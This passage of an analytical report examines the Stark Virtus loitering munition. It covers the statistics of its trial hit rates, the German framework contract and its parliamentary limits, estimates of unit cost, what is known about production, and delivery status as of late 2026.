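| Ohrdruf, April 2026 | Bundeswehr Planning Office | Fixed and moving | – | Network engaged targets successfully | SPARTANAT |
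| Mainly Meppen, August 2026 | Bundeswehr | Hard targets | – | Successful | hartpunkt, Großwald |

Four launches are very few, so the October misses are compatible with a wide range of true hit rates, from zero to about 53% at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that every Virtus attack has the same chance p of hitting and that no attack affects another. The chance of four misses in a row is then (1 − p)⁴, which is one in 10,000 for a drone that hits 90% of the time. For a drone that hits 53% of the time, it is about 5%, the usual cut-off for calling a result too unlikely.

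That range includes a rate the Bundeswehr might accept. In September, hartpunkt reported that the Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25% effective hits in combat from this class of munition. A drone with a 25% hit rate would miss all four times in about 32% of such trials.

The 53% limit also depends heavily on the shots being independent. If one software fault caused both misses in Kenya and another caused both at Munster, there were only two independent failures, and the limit rises to about 78%. If the same fault caused all four misses, the limit rises to 95%, and the trials are almost no guide to how Virtus would perform once Stark had fixed that fault.

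Proving a high hit rate takes many more launches. A drone with a true rate of exactly 90% would hit 28 times in a row about 5.2% of the time and 29 times in a row about 4.7%, so showing a rate above 90% at 95% confidence takes 29 hits without a miss, or 46 launches with one miss. Even the HX-2's 17 hits in 17 launches only show a rate above about 84%. Breuer may have been reporting the share of shots that hit, which is a valid way to describe a trial, but ten hits in ten launches would also be "more than 90%" and would only show a true rate above about 74%.

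### Why the October and December results can both be accurate

A drone with a constant 90% hit rate would almost never miss four independent shots in a row, so something probably changed between October and December, or the two results measure different things.

Stark may have improved the drone in the roughly two months between the trials. The company was still adapting the German version, and a software correction can remove a fault from every drone at once. But neither Stark nor the Bundeswehr has publicly explained the October misses, so it isn't possible to check whether a particular correction solved the problem.

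The conditions may also have been easier in December. The HX-2's record illustrates how much conditions can matter. After hitting in all 17 launches at Munster, it hit in only five of 14 cases in Ukraine, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. If the true hit rate had been the same in both places, all nine misses would fall in Ukraine only about once in 10,000 times. The reported causes included unstable video and a limited ability to acquire targets, and most were unrelated to Russian air defences.

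In a statement to Bloomberg quoted by Pflüger, Helsing said it was confident the test results would carry over to the battlefield, including under electronic warfare. The HX-2 did better again, though still in an exercise, when American soldiers in Lithuania scored 15 kills and two near misses with it in 17 engagements, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026). No comparable combat count has appeared for Virtus, so its trial results could be as poor a guide to its performance at the front as the HX-2's.

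Finally, the measure may have changed. Kohanets and Frolova use both "hit probability" and "probability of destroying targets" for Breuer's figure. The two can differ, since a warhead might destroy a truck by exploding beside it or hit a tank without destroying it. The rate also depends on which launches are counted. In the combat reports on the HX-2 that Pflüger quotes from the newspaper Welt, nearly one drone in five crashed on launch or was lost in flight to jamming or technical defects. A trial that counts only the drones that reach their targets would exclude those losses.

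A combined hit rate for two drones can also hide poor results from one of them. At Munster, the HX-2's 17 hits and Virtus's two misses add up to 17 hits in 19 launches, or 89%, even though Virtus hit nothing. There is no evidence that Breuer calculated his figure this way, and the video of a successful Virtus strike shows it could hit a target by December. But without separate counts for each drone, the 90% can't be treated as a measured hit rate for Virtus.

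One drone is usually enough at a 90% hit rate, but at the 25% that the Bundeswehr apparently expects as a minimum in combat, each hit takes four drones on average. A commander who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit would then have to send about eight.

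## Orders, price and production

An army can send eight drones after one target only if it has plenty of them and can afford to replace them. For Virtus, that depends on the contract Germany signed in February 2026 and on factories whose output Stark has not disclosed.

### The German order and its ceiling

The Bundeswehr had bought Virtus once before, for trials. In April 2025 a defence ministry spokesperson confirmed contracts with Stark and Helsing for "a large number of loitering munitions", which soldiers would test over an extended period, according to Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*.

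The 2026 contract is a framework agreement, which sets terms and a ceiling for later orders without committing the buyer to all of them. Before the vote on the contract, the Financial Times obtained procurement documents submitted to the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. Page (2026) reports in *Germany awards Stark and Helsing contracts to deliver next-generation strike drones* that Stark's and Helsing's first batches were worth €269 million each. Options for later orders could raise Helsing's total to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion.

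On 25 February the committee approved both first batches but limited orders from each company to €1 billion. The limit is about 35% of Stark's original ceiling and 68% of Helsing's. After the first batch, the ministry can order up to roughly €731 million more from Stark.

Parliament probably also has to approve any of those orders above €1 billion, but not smaller ones. Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) and the left-wing newspaper junge Welt both mention approval only for orders above that amount, while Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* describes a new approval for every order under the agreement.

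According to a Reuters report relayed by DroneXL (2026), the lawmakers feared that the ministry would effectively commit billions for years ahead without parliament having a say. junge Welt attributes the limit to the speed of drone development, since new defences or tactics can make a current model obsolete within months.

Stark will also have to compete for later orders. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat on the committee, described the February decision as the start of a programme worth about €9 billion, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). On 15 April the committee approved a third loitering munition, Rheinmetall's FV-014. Janes (2026) gives it a range of up to 100 km and an endurance of 70 minutes, fairly close to the figures for Virtus.

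Some German politicians objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark because he had made comments hostile to liberal democracy, and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, called for clarity about Thiel's influence. According to AFP, Stark replied that Thiel owns less than 10% and has no special access to technical details or insight into operational decisions, and Pistorius said the company had confirmed this in writing and that there were "absolutely no concerns".

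### Stark's figure of €2.9 billion

In September 2026 Stark gave different figures of €275 million for the first batch and €2.9 billion for the framework. Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) points out that the larger figure isn't in the Bundestag's record.

The €2.9 billion figure is almost certainly the old option ceiling of €2.86 billion, rounded up. DroneXL wrote in February that the old ceilings were gone, but according to junge Welt, the ministry can still apply for orders above €1 billion under the same agreements. If so, Stark can correctly describe its contract as worth up to €2.9 billion, but parliament has not released most of that money and may never do so.

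The gap between €269 million and €275 million is about 2%. It could come from a price adjustment or a small addition to the order, but Stark has not publicly explained why it uses the higher figure.

| Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| €269 million | First batch from Stark, approved in February 2026 | Page |
| €275 million | First batch, as Stark described it in September 2026 | Großwald |
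| €1 billion | Limit for Stark before a new parliamentary approval | Table.Media |
| €2.86 billion | Stark's first batch plus all options | Page |
| About €9 billion | Whole German attack drone programme, all makers | AFP |

### Buying before the drone is finished

According to the Bundeswehr text in CPM Defence Network, the contracts for Virtus and the HX-2 allow development, testing, qualification and preparations for use to overlap, so the Bundeswehr can receive some drones for training before qualification is complete.

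Most of the drones are due later. Stark says the contract provides for several thousand systems within two years of successful qualification, so each month of delay in qualification moves the delivery deadline back a month. If Virtus qualifies in early 2027, the two years end in early 2029.

An innovation clause obliges both companies to keep supplying upgraded versions. The ministry wants the technology to remain state of the art for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). Without the clause, the Bundeswehr could still be receiving a 2026 design in 2029. It isn't publicly known whether Stark must also upgrade drones already in storage, or who would pay. Fitting a new camera or radio to an old drone is harder than loading new software.

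The contracts also set conditions for early termination. The Bundeswehr text links these conditions to the fast pace of drone development but doesn't list them. They may cover a drone that fails to qualify or falls too far behind its rivals.

Upgrades and qualification can slow each other, because test results apply only to the version tested. A new radio might require new data link tests, and a new warhead would require more live firings. The Bundeswehr says its faster approach still requires proof of safety, function and effect, so the value of the innovation clause will depend partly on how much retesting each upgrade needs.

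### What one Virtus costs

The documents the Financial Times saw had the quantities blacked out, but Großwald reports 2,200 Virtus and 4,300 HX-2, at about €270 million for each type. It lists the budget committee, the ministry and both manufacturers as its sources, without specifying which supplied the numbers. DroneXL reports "several thousand units" from each company, which is compatible with Großwald's figures, though 2,200 is a small number to call several thousand.

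| | Virtus | HX-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported first batch | about €270 million | about €270 million |
| Reported quantity | 2,200 | 4,300 |
| Average per unit | about €123,000 | about €63,000 |
| Units for €1 billion at that average | about 8,100 | about 15,900 |
| Units at the original option ceiling | about 23,300 | about 23,300 |

The last row of the table is a partial check on the quantities. At Großwald's average prices, the original ceilings would have bought almost exactly the same number of drones from each company. The ministry may have taken options on equal quantities, which would explain why Stark's ceiling was nearly twice Helsing's, a difference that Page calls unexplained. But the match could be a coincidence, and it supports only the ratio between the two prices. If both reported quantities were twice the true ones, the numbers in the last row would still match.

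The €123,000 is an average for the whole contract and is probably more than the price of one drone. The purchase also includes training equipment, peripheral systems and documentation, according to the government description quoted in Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* (2026). If these made up 20% of the cost, the average for the drone itself would be about €98,000. Their actual share is not public.

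Later orders could cost less per drone, because the Bundeswehr would already have much of the training equipment and Stark would be building more drones. They could cost more if upgrades added expensive parts. The estimate of 8,100 drones for €1 billion is therefore rough.

At the average price, the eight drones a commander might send after one target would cost nearly €1 million. That may still be worth spending to destroy a modern tank, which costs several million euros, but not to destroy a truck.

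Virtus compares less well with the HX-2, because it is nearly twice the price and has to hit almost twice as often to match the HX-2's cost per hit. It could still be worth the money against targets beyond the HX-2's range or too tough for the HX-2's warhead. Virtus is also much heavier, at about 31 kg against the 12 kg DroneXL gives for the HX-2, and crews can land it after practice flights.

### Factories and output

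Stark's production claims have changed over time. In autumn 2025, Horstmann forecast thousands of drones from January 2026. That December, Stark and TDW said their warhead test opened the way for several thousand systems by 2027, according to Militarnyi. The contract announcement two months later tied the several thousand to qualification, which could put the end of deliveries in 2029. None of these statements is a record of drones built, and they don't strictly contradict one another, since a company can be ready to build drones long before a customer accepts them.

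The best-documented factory is in Swindon, in southern England. Militarnyi reports that it covers 3,700 square metres and has more than 50 jobs, a number Stark expects to rise above 100. Those jobs include software, electronics, flight operations and engineering as well as manufacturing, so the total doesn't show how many people assemble drones. Stark has not published monthly or annual output for the site.

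Even less is known about production elsewhere. Nordic Defence Sector lists facilities in Sweden, Ukraine, Germany and the UK without describing what each one does. Pflüger's article for IMI cites a February 2026 report by Defence Express that Stark was building a production plant in Ukraine. Page reports that Stark has bought AeroMass Technologies, which builds supply chains for defence manufacturers, to help it expand production.

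Stark opened a site in Lithuania in November 2026. In the company's announcement, reproduced in CPM Defence Network's *STARK stärkt Präsenz an Nato-Ostflanke mit Litauen-Standort* (2026), Horstmann describes the site's purpose as working with German and Baltic forces, supporting their training and adapting Stark's systems to their needs, so it appears not to be a factory.

Building the first batch of 2,200 drones in two years would mean making about 92 a month. Building 8,100 in the same time, enough to reach the €1 billion limit, would mean making about 340 a month. Helsing says its first factory can make 450 HX-2s a month and could reach 1,000, according to Janes. Those figures are also a maker's claims, and the HX-2 is a smaller drone, but they make 92 Virtus a month look achievable without an especially large factory. Stark has not published a comparable figure.

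Helsing estimates in the same Janes article that, in a war, the Bundeswehr would need 120,000 HX-2s to last the 60 days it would take to increase production. Helsing has an interest in a high estimate, but even a tenth of that number would be more than five times the reported first batch of Virtus.

| | Virtus, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Production plans | "Several thousand" by 2027, according to Stark and TDW in December 2025 |
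| Factory capacity | No public figure |
| German order | "Several thousand" according to STARK; 2,200 in the first batch according to Großwald |
| Delivered under the German order | No public figure |
| Delivered to Denmark and Ukraine | No public figures |

### Deliveries by December 2026

Stark said in February 2026 that deliveries to the Bundeswehr would begin that year, while Großwald expected them in early 2027. On 23 September Stark still planned to make the first delivery "soon", according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026). ntv's *Bundeswehr bekommt neue Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) reported that the delivery would go to Lithuania, where Germany is stationing its 45th Armoured Brigade.

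According to the Bundeswehr text of 19 November, after the live firings at Meppen, the first deliveries were still planned for the remaining weeks of 2026. No public report from the following two weeks confirms a delivery. The brigade is to be the first large unit to receive loitering munitions, from 2027.

The brigade may have used Virtus before then. Linnemann (2026), in *Brigade 45 „Litauen“ testet Loitering Munition*, announced that the brigade would try loitering munitions for the first time in an exercise in Lithuania from 17 November. Linnemann names Stark, Helsing and Rheinmetall as the Bundeswehr's suppliers but doesn't specify whose munitions the brigade would fly. Any Virtus in the exercise could have come from the 2025 trial purchase or from Stark itself, so its presence would not show that deliveries under the new contract had begun.

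The army also needs soldiers to operate the drones. Its chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, plans six drone units, according to DroneXL. The first, with 60 to 150 soldiers, should be ready by 2027, and the other five by 2029.

Denmark is also introducing Virtus. The drones will be based in Varde, in western Denmark, with the Intelligence Regiment. Its soldiers were the first Danes to train on them. Nordic Defence Sector quotes the head of the Danish army, Major General Peter H. Boysen, saying that it is important to acquire new capabilities quickly, but gives no quantity, price or delivery date. The training shows that Stark could supply working drones to a second NATO army, though a course may need only a few.
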